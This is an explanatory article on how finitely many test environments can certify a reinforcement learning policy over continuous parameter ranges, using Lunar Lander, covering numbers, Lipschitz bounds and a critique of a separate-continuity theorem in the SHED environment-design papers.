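# Evaluating a learned policy across a continuous range of environments with a finite set of tests

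## What does it mean to evaluate a policy over a range of environments?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to what it does. Someone has to test how well a policy performs before it steers a robot or lands a craft, but the conditions it meets later will rarely match the test conditions exactly. Friction, payload, gravity and wind vary continuously, so each can take infinitely many values, and an evaluator can test only a few of them.

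Common practice often ignores how a policy performs across a range of environments. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for certifying policies that outside vendors supply as sealed software, describes current evaluation as largely based on the average score in a nominal test environment.

### Episodes, returns and the performance function

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action), a reward rule, and a distribution over starting states. Often the agent sees only part of the state, and the policy then works from observations or their history. One run from a starting state to a stopping point, such as a crash or a time limit, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. That sum may not exist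 if an episode can go on forever. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that researchers therefore either end the episode after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

A family of environments also requires an environment parameter θ, which is a quantity, or a vector of d quantities, that stays fixed throughout an episode and determines which environment the policy faces. The parameter space Θ is the set of all values of θ that the evaluator wants to make a claim about.

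The literature has two names for such a family, with slightly different definitions. In a contextual Markov decision process, θ is called the context, and the survey's definition requires it to stay fixed within an episode. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the underspecified decision process, whose free parameters may change at every time step. Their example is an extra force that pushes a robot around. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), an underspecified process becomes a contextual one when the agent's observations include θ, although the survey also allows contexts that the agent cannot see. The fixed version is natural for gravity or a friction coefficient, and it keeps Θ small, since a parameter that could change at each of 1,000 steps would require a vector 1,000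 times as long.

Θ need not be continuous at all. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, a random seed determines the level, and level 41 has no more in common with level 42 than with level 9,000. Physical parameters are different. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) gives friction, elasticity and mass as typical cases, all of them coefficients in the differential equations that govern a system, and for these it makes sense to ask how far apart two environments are. (Whether environments that lie close together also produce similar scores is a separate matter.)

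The performance function J(π,θ) is the expected return of policy π in the environment with parameter θ. The expectation averages over all randomness within an episode, which comes from the starting state, the transitions, and any random choices the policy makes. Notation varies between papers, and θ does not always refer to the environment. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which presents a method for training robust policies in simulation, writes the same function with θ for the weights of the policy's network and p for the physical parameters.

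It helps if J ranges from 0 to 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) ensures this by using rewards between 0 and 1 and averaging them over the steps of the episode. If rewards have no natural limits, the evaluator can choose which returns count as 0 and 1, and interpolate between them.

### A landing craft

*Lunar Lander*, a standard simulated environment from the public library Gymnasium, is a convenient example. A craft starts at the top of the screen and must land on a pad. At each step the policy fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines, or does nothing. It gains points for getting closer to the pad and slowing down, loses points for tilting and burning fuel, and receives 100 more for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. An episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. The user can set gravity anywhere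 between 0 and −12 (the default is −10) and can also set the wind strength (the recommended range is 0 to 20).

Dividing the size of the gravity setting by 12 and the wind strength by 20 makes each run from 0 to 1. Then θ = (gravity, wind), d = 2, and Θ is the unit square, with default gravity at about 0.83. An episode scores 0 if its return is 0 or less, 1 if its return is 200 or more, and proportionally in between. J(π,θ) is the expected score. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) also varies a third setting, turbulence, in its experiments on the same craft. Holding turbulence constant keeps Θ two-dimensional.

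We can picture J as the height of a surface above the square, with gravity increasing to the right and wind increasing toward the back. If the policy was trained at moderate gravity in light wind, the surface probably has a plateau close to 1 around that point and slopes down toward the back, where the craft drifts and misses the pad more often. It may drop more abruptly to the right, because under strong gravity an engine that fires a moment too late no longer prevents a crash. In the far right corner, where both gravity and wind are strong, J may be 0. The surface could also dip at the left edge, because a policy trained under moderate gravity may never get the craft to settle when there is hardly any. All of this is guesswork, and an evaluator can only guess before testing the policy in these environments.

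Published surfaces show some of the same features. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained each policy for a simulated one-legged hopping robot at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) and then changed the mass. Even a slight change made the hopper fall over, so J plotted against mass is a narrow ridge. A policy trained on masses spread around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 did almost equally well at every mass they tested. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports each policy's returns on a 15 × 15 grid of 225 environments, with two physical parameters each scaled from 0.1 to 4.5 times the default value. Training covered values only up to 3.0 times the default. Returns stayed high in most tasks when one parameter was beyond that limit, but dropped sharply when both were far beyond it.

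### Average, worst case, or the whole surface

An evaluator may want any of three things from J, and the choice matters because a policy can do well on one and very badly on another.

The average is ∫ J(π,θ) p(θ) dθ, where p is a stated probability distribution over Θ. It predicts how well the policy will do over many uses if conditions follow p. Packer, Gao and colleagues note in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that algorithms meant to generalise often assume such a distribution and maximise the expected reward under it.

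Domain randomisation, a popular training method, has the same target. The designer chooses a range for each parameter, the simulator draws new values at random for each episode, and the policy learns to do well on average across them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised the look of simulated images rather than the physics, hoping that, with enough variety, the network would treat the real world as "just another variation". Their detector, trained on simulated images alone, located real objects to within 1.5 cm. But as Dennis and colleagues point out, good average performance does not guarantee good performance in any particular hard configuration.

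The worst case is the lowest value of J(π,θ) over Θ. It is the natural target when a single failure is unacceptable, or when nobody can justify a choice of p. Dennis and colleagues match the two targets to old rules for decisions under ignorance. Averaging with equal weights is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, and maximising the worst case is Wald's maximin rule.

A policy's average score can be far from its worst-case score. Suppose policy A scores 0 where gravity and wind both exceed 0.776, and 1 everywhere else on the square. The region where it fails has sides of 0.224 and so an area of about 0.05. If all parameter values are equally likely, A's average is 0.95 and its worst case is 0. Policy B scores 0.9 everywhere, so it has a lower average than A but a much higher worst case. A's average and worst case would be about the same if its score instead fell steadily from 1 at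 the edge of a circle in the middle of the square, with a radius of about 0.22, to 0 at the circle's center.

A fixed policy's average also depends on p, so a reported average means little without its distribution. If the craft only flies where gravity and wind are both above 0.5, the bad corner makes up a fifth of that region and policy A averages 0.80. If the wind never exceeds 0.7, policy A averages 1.

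Judging a policy by its worst case also has drawbacks. Packer and colleagues observe that a robust policy may give up performance on many variants of an environment in order not to fail on a few. And if Θ contains a combination of gravity and wind in which no policy could land, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the worst case no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. One remedy, which Dennis and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage, is to measure regret, the shortfall from the best result achievable in the same environment. Every policy then has zero regret where landing is impossible. Another remedy is to compromise between the two targets, as Rajeswaran and colleagues do by training on the worst-scoring fraction of environments, for instance the worst tenth. Averaged over its worst tenth, policy A scores 0.5, since half of that tenth is the bad corner, and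 policy B scores 0.9.

The most demanding target is the whole surface, an estimate of J(π,θ) with a known margin of error at every θ in Θ. From it, one can compute the average under any p and the worst case, and see where the policy fails. GS and colleagues aim for something like this. They run a policy over a dense grid of sensor and actuator noise intensities and use the resulting "robustness surface" to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the policy is fit for use. For the landing craft, that domain might be "any gravity, as long as the wind stays below 0.7", which is more useful to an operator than a grade of 0.95.

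### What a finite list of scores implies

In practice, the evaluator chooses a finite test set of n environments, θ₁, …, θₙ, and runs the policy in each. Li and colleagues used 10 environments for *Lunar Lander*, and also tried 30 and 40. Each run, or rollout, gives only a noisy sample of J, because two rollouts at the same θ can end differently. In *Lunar Lander*, the craft starts with a random push, and the wind, whose maximum strength is the parameter, gusts in a pattern with a random offset.

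More rollouts reduce this kind of error. If scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which GS and colleagues apply to returns, gives 95% confidence that J is at most about 0.12 below the observed mean after 100 rollouts, and at most about 0.04 below it after 1,000. Rollouts are not always independent, however. Consecutive episodes in Gymnasium were statistically dependent until Gymnasium changed its simulator to draw a new wind offset at every reset.

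More rollouts at the tested points give no information about the untested ones. Even if the evaluator knew, without any noise, that J equals exactly 1 at all n test environments, J could still be 0 at every other point of the square. Since n points have no area, the average under equal weights would then be 0 too, so a perfect test record is compatible with the worst possible value of either summary. A few lines of code could make a policy that observes gravity and wind land at the n tested settings and cut the engines at all others. Training is unlikely to produce such a policy, but the evidence for that has to come from something other than the scores.

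Similarly for learning, according to the survey, the structure of a contextual decision process alone is almost certainly not enough to prove any guarantee of generalisation, because it is easy to design families in which experience with some contexts doesn't help with others. A guarantee needs some further assumption. Modi and colleagues assume that transition probabilities and rewards change at most in proportion to the distance between contexts. Li and colleagues assume directly that a small enough change in a parameter changes the score only slightly. Under assumptions like these, a score at one point is evidence about its neighbourhood, and finitely many neighbourhoods might cover Θ. An evaluator who distrusts them can draw the test environments independently at random from p and make statements only about the average score, or about how much of Θ the policy does badly on, without assuming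 anything about the shape of J.

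## How can finitely many environments stand in for infinitely many?

To use a score as evidence about neighbouring environments, we need to know how far away they are and how quickly performance can change over that distance. With every parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, as before, we take the distance between two environments to be the largest difference in any one parameter. In *Lunar Lander*, the environments (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5) are 0.2 apart, because the wind differs by 0.2 and gravity by only 0.1. For the rate of change, suppose there is a number L such that, for every pair of environments in Θ,

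|J(π,θ) − J(π,θ′)| ≤ L · distance(θ,θ′).

A function with this property is Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant. The condition rules out cliffs in every direction, including directions in which gravity and wind change together. (Whether it is enough to assume continuity in each parameter separately is a question of its own.)

### The covering argument

The covering radius r of a test set is the greatest distance from any point of Θ to its nearest test environment. It is also the smallest radius at which balls around the test environments cover Θ. With the maximum-coordinate distance, these balls are squares or cubes with sides of 2r.

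Any untested environment θ in Θ is at most r away from its nearest test environment θᵢ, by the definition of r. So, by the Lipschitz condition, the policy's score J(π,θ) is within L·r of its score in that test, J(π,θᵢ).

Pronzato (2017), in *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs*, gives the same bound for predicting the output of computer simulations, and calls the construction naive. It still covers all three things an evaluator may want from J. Giving each environment the score of its nearest test produces an estimate of the whole surface that is never off by more than L·r. The worst-case performance lies between the lowest test score and that score minus L·r. For the average under a distribution p, the evaluator weights each test score by the probability of the region nearest to it, and the error is again at most L·r. If the lander's policy scores at least 0.82 in 100 tests with r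 = 0.05, and L = 1, then it scores at least 0.77 everywhere on the square. (This assumes exact scores. Noise from rollouts adds its own margin.)

We can often estimate J better by using all the tests instead of only the nearest. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) explains that a score y at one test limits J at distance t to the range from y − L·t to y + L·t. The evaluator can combine these limits from all tests and put the estimate halfway between the tightest upper and lower ones. Suppose L = 1 and two tests of a single parameter lie 0.1 apart. If they score 0.5 and 0.6, J must follow a straight line between them, which leaves no uncertainty. If both score 0.5, J at the midpoint could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The gain depends on the scores and is smallest when they are equal.

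All of this assumes L is known. The steepest slope between any two test scores gives only a lower bound on L, because J could be much steeper somewhere between the tests.

### Continuity without a known rate

The argument also works under a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. Suppose J differs by at most ω(t) between any two environments at distance t, where ω never decreases as t grows and goes to 0 as t goes to 0. Then, by the same steps, the value of J in every untested environment is within ω(r) of its value in the nearest tested one. The function ω is called a modulus of continuity, and the Lipschitz case is ω(t) = L·t.

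A modulus of continuity always exists if J is continuous in θ and Θ is closed and bounded. Let ω(t) be the largest change in J between any two environments at most t apart, and suppose that ω(t) does not go to 0 as t does. Then for some ε > 0 there are pairs of environments, as close together as we like, whose scores differ by at least ε. Because Θ is closed and bounded, we can choose a sequence of these pairs in which both environments converge to the same point θ* in Θ. Since J is continuous at θ*, both scores converge to J(π,θ*), which contradicts their differing by at least ε.

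A finite test set therefore exists for any tolerance ε. We can build one by choosing r so that ω(r) ≤ ε, drawing a box around Θ, dividing the box into cells of width at most r, and testing one point of Θ in every cell that contains any. There are finitely many cells, and every environment is within r of the test in its cell.

Θ must be both closed and bounded. Suppose J(θ) = ½ + ½ sin(1/θ) for 0 < θ ≤ 1. J is continuous on this range, but it swings between 0 and 1 infinitely often as θ approaches 0. The smallest tested value is the nearest test for every environment below it, so no finite test set is accurate for all of those environments. Adding θ = 0 makes the range closed, but no value of J(0) makes J continuous there. A payload with no upper limit could cause the same problem at large values.

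The number of tests needed depends on ω, which depends on the policy, so the proof doesn't give that number. If one ω holds for every policy in a class, the class is called equicontinuous, and one test set works for the whole class. The evaluator can then fix the test set before seeing any particular policy.

### What a cover costs

The covering number of Θ at radius r is the smallest number of points needed so that every point in Θ is within distance r of at least one of them. For the unit cube with the maximum-coordinate distance, this number is exactly k^d when r = 1/(2k) and k is a positive whole number. To reach it, we divide each of the d axes into k equal parts, which makes k^d cells, and test the centre of every cell. Every point in a cell is within 1/(2k) of its centre.

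No arrangement of k^d tests has a smaller radius. A ball of radius r has volume (2r)^d, so n balls can cover a cube of volume 1 only if n(2r)^d ≥ 1. With n = k^d, this gives r ≥ 1/(2k).

To keep L·r within a tolerance ε, k must be at least L/(2ε). With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the smallest k is 10, so the evaluator needs 10 tests for one parameter, 100 for two, 1,000 for three and 100,000,000 for eight. Running the eight-parameter tests once each, at one per second, would take more than three years. With d parameters, halving ε or doubling L multiplies the number of tests by 2^d.

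| Number of parameters (L = 1) | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 100,000,000 | 25,600,000,000 |

L = 1 is also an optimistic choice. When J and every parameter run from 0 to 1, it means performance can drop from best to worst only over the full width of the range. The earlier policy, whose score falls steadily from 1 at the edge of a circle of radius 0.22 to 0 at its centre, has a slope of 1/0.22 in straight-line distance. In maximum-coordinate distance, L is about 6.43, because a diagonal step is √2 times as long as its largest coordinate. A tolerance of 0.05 then requires 65 tests per axis, or 4,225 in all. With ω(t) = √t, which allows very steep changes over short distances, the same tolerance requires 200 per axis, or 40,000 in all. If the score drops abruptly to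 0 in one corner, no L exists and the argument does not apply.

### Why no other method does better

In the worst case, a cleverer use of the scores can't make up for a smaller test set. To prove this, we drop the 0 to 1 scale so that scores can be negative. Given any n test environments, let g(θ) be L times the distance from θ to the nearest of them. Both g and −g are 0 at every test, and both satisfy the Lipschitz condition, since moving θ by a distance t changes its distance to the nearest test by at most t.

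An evaluator who sees n scores of 0 therefore cannot tell whether the performance function is g or −g. At the point farthest from all tests, g equals L·r and −g equals −L·r. Any estimate for that point is off by at least L·r in one of the two cases, so no method can guarantee a smaller error. Krieg and Ullrich call g a fooling function. Adding ½ to both functions returns them to the 0 to 1 scale, as long as L·r is at most ½. So if the lander's policy scores exactly 0.5 in all 100 tests of the grid, and L = 1, no analysis of those scores can rule out a worst-case performance of 0.45.

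Guaranteeing an accurate estimate of the average also takes many fixed tests when there are many parameters. For L = 1 and equal weights, Krieg and Ullrich prove that the best guaranteed error with n fixed tests lies between n^(−1/d)/8 and n^(−1/d). With eight parameters and a tolerance of 0.05, the lower bound implies at least 1,526 tests. This minimum is far below 100,000,000, but it grows exponentially with d. Random sampling avoids this growth for the average, if the evaluator accepts a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

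Assuming a smoother J does not remove the exponential growth either. Krieg and Ullrich describe a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about functions whose values and derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. With fewer than 2^(d/2) tests (for even d), no method can guarantee an error below 1 at every point, and guessing 0 everywhere guarantees an error of at most 1 without any tests. This threshold is 16 tests for eight parameters and over a million for 40.

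Even where smoothness does not help, the number of tests may grow only polynomially with d if J is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few parameters, at least when the evaluator measures the error on average over Θ. The evaluator would have to justify this assumption about J from knowledge of the system, as with L.

Choosing each test after seeing the earlier scores does not lower the worst-case error bound. If every score comes back as 0, the evaluator's rule for choosing tests produces a definite list of n environments, and we can build g around that list. Whether the performance function is g or −g, every score is 0, so the rule produces this same list and the evaluator cannot tell the two functions apart. The worst-case error is therefore again at least L times the covering radius of the list, which is no smaller than the best radius for n fixed points.

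The same limit applies to a search for the lowest score. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022) reports A. G. Sukharev's finding that test sets with the smallest possible covering radius are optimal for worst-case global optimisation of Lipschitz functions, even compared with adaptive strategies, and the best placement does not depend on the Lipschitz constant L.

The proof requires that both g and −g are possible, so it doesn't rule out gains from adaptive testing when they aren't. Suppose the evaluator knows that the score only falls as wind increases, starting above 0.5 and ending below it, and wants to find the wind strength at which the score crosses 0.5. With 10 tests fixed in advance, the best guaranteed error is 1/22 of the range. Always testing the middle of the remaining interval reduces it to 1/2,048. Adaptive testing may also need far fewer tests on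 a particular J that is far from the worst case, but it can't improve the guarantee for Lipschitz functions in general.

### The same count in learning

Modi and colleagues found that covering numbers also govern how hard it is to learn good policies for a continuous range of environments. In their setting, the agent sees the context θ before each episode, chooses a policy for it, and learns from the outcome. The contexts may arrive in any order, even one an adversary picks.

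Their smoothness condition applies to the dynamics and rewards, not J itself. For any two contexts at distance φ, and any state and action, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities must sum to at most L_p·φ, and the expected rewards must differ by at most L_r·φ.

Their algorithm, *Cover-Rmax*, covers the context space with balls of radius

r₀ = min(ε/(8H·L_p), ε/(8L_r)),

where H is the horizon and ε is the shortfall from the best possible score that the agent may accept. It pools the experience from all contexts in the same ball, as if they were one environment. Within each ball, it pretends that actions it has not yet tried often enough earn the maximum reward, which leads the agent to try them. The horizon appears in r₀ because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over an episode. With H = 100, ε = 0.1 and both smoothness constants equal to 1, r₀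 is 0.000125, and the unit square needs 16 million balls in maximum-coordinate distance.

With high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent falls short by more than ε is at most of order N·H²·S·A/ε³, multiplied by S plus logarithmic terms. Here N is the covering number at radius r₀, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

Modi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. They place a separate learning problem at each of many contexts, choose the best actions for each independently, and make the differences between the problems fade with distance from these contexts so that the smoothness condition holds. What the agent learns at one of these contexts is then useless at the others, so the expected number of poor episodes is at least of order N′·S·A/ε², where N′ is the covering number at a radius of 1280e⁴·H·ε/(H−2).

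Both bounds grow with a covering number, and exponentially with d as ε shrinks, but they are far apart in practice. The radius in the lower bound is about 70,000 times ε, so a single ball covers the unit cube unless ε is below roughly 1/140,000. The lower bound is therefore evidence of the rate of growth, but it is little help in estimating how many episodes a real agent would need.

This result counts the poor episodes of an agent that is still learning, whereas an evaluator has a finished policy and needs only one number, J, in each ball. The proof with g and −g shows that evaluation requires many tests. The remedy is similar in both problems, though. If every environment is a weighted mixture of d base environments, and θ gives the weights, Modi and colleagues prove a bound that is polynomial in d.

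### Grids and other test sets

A grid of cell centres is the best test set for a cube in maximum-coordinate distance, and its covering radius is easy to calculate. Its main drawback is that the number of tests must be a d-th power. LaValle (2020), in *Making good grids*, notes that any leftover tests can go anywhere without affecting the radius. For instance, 120 tests of the lander cover the square no better than 100 do. If the radius were below 0.05, each test would cover a square with sides shorter than 0.1. Such a square contains at most one of the 121 points that form 11 rows of 11, spaced 0.1 apart and including the corners, so 120 squares must miss at least one point. With 121 tests, the radius drops from 0.05 to about 0.045.

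The radius also depends on where the centres are. Testing ten values per axis that include both 0 and 1 gives a radius of 1/18, or about 0.056, because half of each outer ball lies outside the range. A grid of cell centres is also awkward to refine. The evaluator can reuse the old tests only by splitting every cell into an odd number of parts per axis, at least three, so a grid of 100 tests grows to at least 900 at the next step.

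The number of tests needed and their best arrangement both depend on how distance is measured. Suppose L = 1 holds only for ordinary straight-line distance, which is a weaker assumption. By Pronzato's volume bound, a tolerance of 0.05 with eight parameters then requires more than 6 billion tests, and a grid of cell centres requires about 500 billion. In two dimensions, placing tests at the corners of equilateral triangles takes about 23% fewer tests than a square grid, ignoring the edges. In higher dimensions, the best arrangement is mostly unknown.

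Even finding the covering radius of an irregular test set can be hard. Mak and Joseph (2016), in *Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering*, point out that it requires a maximum over infinitely many points, which takes a lot of computation to approximate. Keeping tests far apart is easier. A simple method starts anywhere in Θ and repeatedly adds the point whose nearest existing test is farthest away. Its covering radius is never more than twice the smallest possible with the same number of tests. If the radius after n tests is R, then those tests and the farthest remaining point are n + 1 points that are all at least R apart. Any n balls that cover Θ must include one that contains two of these points, and that ball has a radius of at least R/2. The evaluator can also stop adding tests at any time. *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* (2021) compares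 this method numerically with another that also adds tests step by step, but chooses them using the distribution of distances to the nearest test. The other method gave smaller covering radii on cubes.

Random points cover a range less well than evenly spaced ones. With 100 random values of a single parameter between 0 and 1, the largest gap is typically about 0.05 wide, so the covering radius is around 0.026, about five times that of evenly spaced centres. Zhigljavsky and Noonan find that uniform random sampling also covers high-dimensional sets poorly.

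Besides a small covering radius, an evaluator might want tests that include many values of each parameter. A grid of 100 tests includes only ten values of gravity, and if wind doesn't matter, 90 of the tests are repeats. Pronzato and Müller (2011) raise this concern in *Design of Computer Experiments* about designs that consider only distance. A Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into n equal intervals and puts exactly one test in each, would include 100 values of gravity and 100 of wind. But this rule alone allows all 100 tests to lie on the diagonal of the square, where they cover it no better than a single test in the middle. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) therefore reviews ways to combine the rule with distance criteria.

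Covering nearly all of Θ also takes far fewer tests than covering all of it. Zhigljavsky and Noonan give an example with 512 points in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. Balls of radius 1.35 around these points cover 99.9% of the cube, but full coverage with the same points takes a radius of 2.12. The points farthest from any test are corners of the cube, where every parameter is at an extreme. In the landing example, one such corner combines strong gravity with strong wind.

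## Is continuity in each parameter separately enough?

A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in performance when gravity and wind change together. It is often easier to judge one parameter at a time, for instance how much the lander's score could change if only gravity rose, by 0.05. A published theorem about finite test sets assumes only one-parameter bounds of this kind, in place of a bound on all parameters at once. Whether the theorem is true depends on how one reads that assumption.

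### A teacher that sees only test scores

The theorem belongs to SHED (Synthetically-enhanced Hierarchical Environment Design), a training method that Li and Varakantham (2023) proposed in *A Hierarchical Approach to Environment Design with Generative Trajectory Modeling*. Li and colleagues later published a fuller version with more experiments. In SHED, a teacher program chooses training environments for a student program. The teacher is itself a reinforcement learner, and its actions are values of θ.

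A good choice depends on what the student can already do. The student's policy is a neural network with far too many weights for the teacher to read, so SHED replaces it with a short list of numbers, the student's scores in m evaluation environments that stay the same throughout. In each round, the teacher reads the list and picks a θ, the student trains in that environment, and a new run through the evaluation environments gives a new list. The teacher's reward is

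Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η·cv,

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the old and new scores in evaluation environment i. The term cv is the standard deviation of the m changes divided by the size of their mean, and η is its weight. It penalises a teacher whose student improves in some evaluation environments at the expense of others. Li and Varakantham originally added up the absolute sizes of the changes instead, so a student that got worse everywhere earned its teacher as much as one that improved everywhere by the same amounts. The signed sum in the later version corrects this.

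Each round includes a whole stretch of student training, so real experience for the teacher is slow to collect. SHED therefore trains a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. Given an old list of scores and a θ, the diffusion model produces a plausible new list, and the teacher learns from these synthetic rounds as well as the real ones.

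Li and colleagues trained 50 students in turn, each in 50 environments, so training one teacher took about 2,500 environments. They tested the method on *Lunar Lander*, on a two-legged walker crossing rough terrain, and on mazes. On average, SHED's students did better in unseen test environments than students trained with domain randomisation or earlier methods of environment design. In some individual lander environments, though, students trained with ACCEL, which makes training environments gradually harder through small random edits, did better.

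### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, some finite set of evaluation environments captures the student's general capabilities, so the list of its scores in those environments represents its policy well. The proof assumes that each parameter i has a δᵢ > 0 such that changing θᵢ by at most δᵢ, with the other parameters fixed, changes performance by at most εᵢ.

With one parameter, the proof places tests at intervals of δᵢ along the range, starting half an interval from the lower end. Every value in the range is then within δᵢ of a test, so its score is within εᵢ of that test's score. The range is finite, so the number of tests is too.

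With two parameters, the proof combines every tested gravity with every tested wind. Take any untested environment (g, w), and let (g\*, w\*) be a test with g\* within δ_g of g and w\* within δ_w of w. The proof compares them by way of a third environment, (g, w\*), which has the untested gravity and the tested wind:

|J(g,w) − J(g\*,w\*)| ≤ |J(g,w) − J(g,w\*)| + |J(g,w\*) − J(g\*,w\*)| ≤ ε_w + ε_g.

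By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of the changes at each step. Each further parameter adds a step, so the error with d parameters is at most ε₁ + … + ε_d.

The printed proof contains the same slips in both papers. Its last line gives the bound as δⱼ + δᵢ = δ, which is a distance between parameter values. The bound should be εⱼ + εᵢ = ε, a difference between scores. The list of tested values omits 5/2·δᵢ above the minimum, going straight from 3/2·δᵢ to 7/2·δᵢ. The assumption also includes εᵢ → 0, which cannot be right for a fixed δᵢ, because a score that never changes over a step of δᵢ is constant over the whole range. The sensible reading is that for any εᵢ, however small, there is some δᵢ.

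Another slip leaves part of Θ uncovered. The proof surrounds every test with a box that extends in each direction by the smallest of the δᵢ, but the tests along axis i are δᵢ apart. Suppose δ is 0.05 for gravity and 0.25 for wind. The tested winds are then 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the boxes extend only 0.05 to either side, so they miss 60% of the wind range, including 0.25. Such gaps appear whenever one δᵢ is more than twice the smallest. Extending each box by δᵢ in direction i closes these gaps, and the inequality above still holds. With these larger boxes, tests could be 2δᵢ apart, so the printed grid has about 2^d times as many tests as it needs.

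### Continuous in each parameter, but not in both

Even with these slips corrected, the main problem remains that the assumption does not specify whether δᵢ may depend on the values of the other parameters. If it may, the assumption amounts to continuity in each parameter separately, which is called separate continuity. Joint continuity is continuity in the ordinary sense, where all parameters may change at once.

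The function f(x,y) = 2xy/(x² + y²), with f(0,0) = 0, is a standard example of a function that is continuous in each variable separately but not in both together. If we fix y at any nonzero value, the denominator is never 0, so f is continuous in x. If we fix y at 0, f is 0 for every x. The same holds with x and y exchanged. But on the line y = mx, f equals 2m/(1 + m²) everywhere except at the origin. This value rises from 0 at m = 0 to 1 at m = 1, so f takes every value from 0 to 1 arbitrarily close to the origin and is not continuous there. *Disquisition V* (Wilkins, 2021) proves the discontinuity in several ways.

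Let x and y be the amounts by which two parameters exceed their default values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the policy's score be J = 1 − f. An evaluator who varies one parameter while keeping the other at its default finds a perfect score of 1 in every test. But if both parameters exceed their defaults by the same amount, however small, the score is 0.

No finite grid of boxes can represent this J accurately. One box contains every point with x and y both positive that is close enough to the origin, and J equals 0 at some of these points and comes arbitrarily close to 1 at others. Any single score the evaluator assigns to that box is therefore off by about ½ or more somewhere in it. So the theorem is false if δᵢ may depend on the other parameters.

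At x = 0, J is 1 for every y. As x increases from 0, J stays within 0.1 of that score only while x is at most about 0.05·y. So δ for x can be at most about 0.025 when y = 0.5, and at most about 0.0005 when y = 0.01. This limit shrinks toward 0 as y does, so no single δ works for every y, even though each y has its own.

The proof needs a single δ that works at every gravity in the range for the step from (g, w) to (g, w\*). This step changes the wind while gravity stays at g, which is untested and could be anywhere in the range. A δ_w that holds only at the tested gravities gives no bound on this step.

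Ciesielski and Miller (2015), in *A Continuous Tale on Continuous and Separately Continuous Functions*, trace this mistake to an 1821 textbook in which Augustin-Louis Cauchy stated that separately continuous functions are continuous and proved it with the same two-step inequality. They defend Cauchy because his number system included infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. In that system, continuity in x must also hold when y is infinitesimally far from 0. The function f fails this requirement, so it is not a counterexample there. For ordinary real numbers, however, Cauchy's statement is false. Eduard Heine's counterexample appeared in 1870, and Giuseppe Peano published f, without the factor of 2, in 1884.

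Testing along diagonals as well would not be enough. Peano also gave the function xy²/(x² + y⁴), again set to 0 at the origin, which is continuous along every straight line but equals ½ everywhere on the curve x = y² except at the origin. The problem can be worse with three parameters. Ciesielski and Miller describe a 1905 result of Henri Lebesgue's which implies that some separately continuous function of three variables equals 1 when all three are the same rational number and 0 when all three are the same irrational number. This cannot happen with two parameters. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Separate and joint continuity* explains that a separately continuous function on the plane is jointly continuous at a dense set of points, so every region, however small, contains some. This is of little use to an evaluator because it doesn't indicate how far from such a point the scores remain similar.

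These functions are all contrived, and there is no reason to expect a real lander to have such a performance surface. But a milder form of the problem could still occur if the policy tolerates a change of 0.1 in wind when gravity is weak and crashes after the same change when gravity is strong. An evaluator who measures δ for wind only at weak gravity would then place the tests too far apart.

### The repaired theorem

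Requiring the same δᵢ to work for all values of the other parameters fixes the problem. For every parameter i and every εᵢ > 0, there must be a δᵢ > 0 such that changing θᵢ alone by at most δᵢ changes J by at most εᵢ, wherever in Θ the change starts. Each step of the triangle inequality is then valid. If parameter i has a range of width wᵢ, it needs at most wᵢ/(2δᵢ) tested values, rounded up, and the test set contains every combination of these values. The score at any point in Θ is then within ε₁ + … + ε_d of the score in the test with the nearest value of each parameter.

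Ciesielski and Miller prove that a version of this repair works for functions of two variables. Each fixed wind gives a curve of performance against gravity, and they require these curves to be equicontinuous, meaning that at any given gravity, one δ works for all of them. The same must hold with gravity and wind exchanged. They point out that it is not enough for each curve to be uniformly continuous, meaning that one δ works along its whole length. On a square, every curve of f is uniformly continuous, but the δ differs from curve to curve.

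One parameter doesn't have to meet the stronger requirement. Suppose δ_w holds at every gravity, and the evaluator has already chosen the finitely many winds to test. The remaining step, from (g, w\*) to (g\*, w\*), changes only gravity, with the wind fixed at one of these values. Performance is continuous in gravity at each tested wind, so each has its own positive δ for gravity. Since there are finitely many, the smallest is also positive and works at every tested wind.

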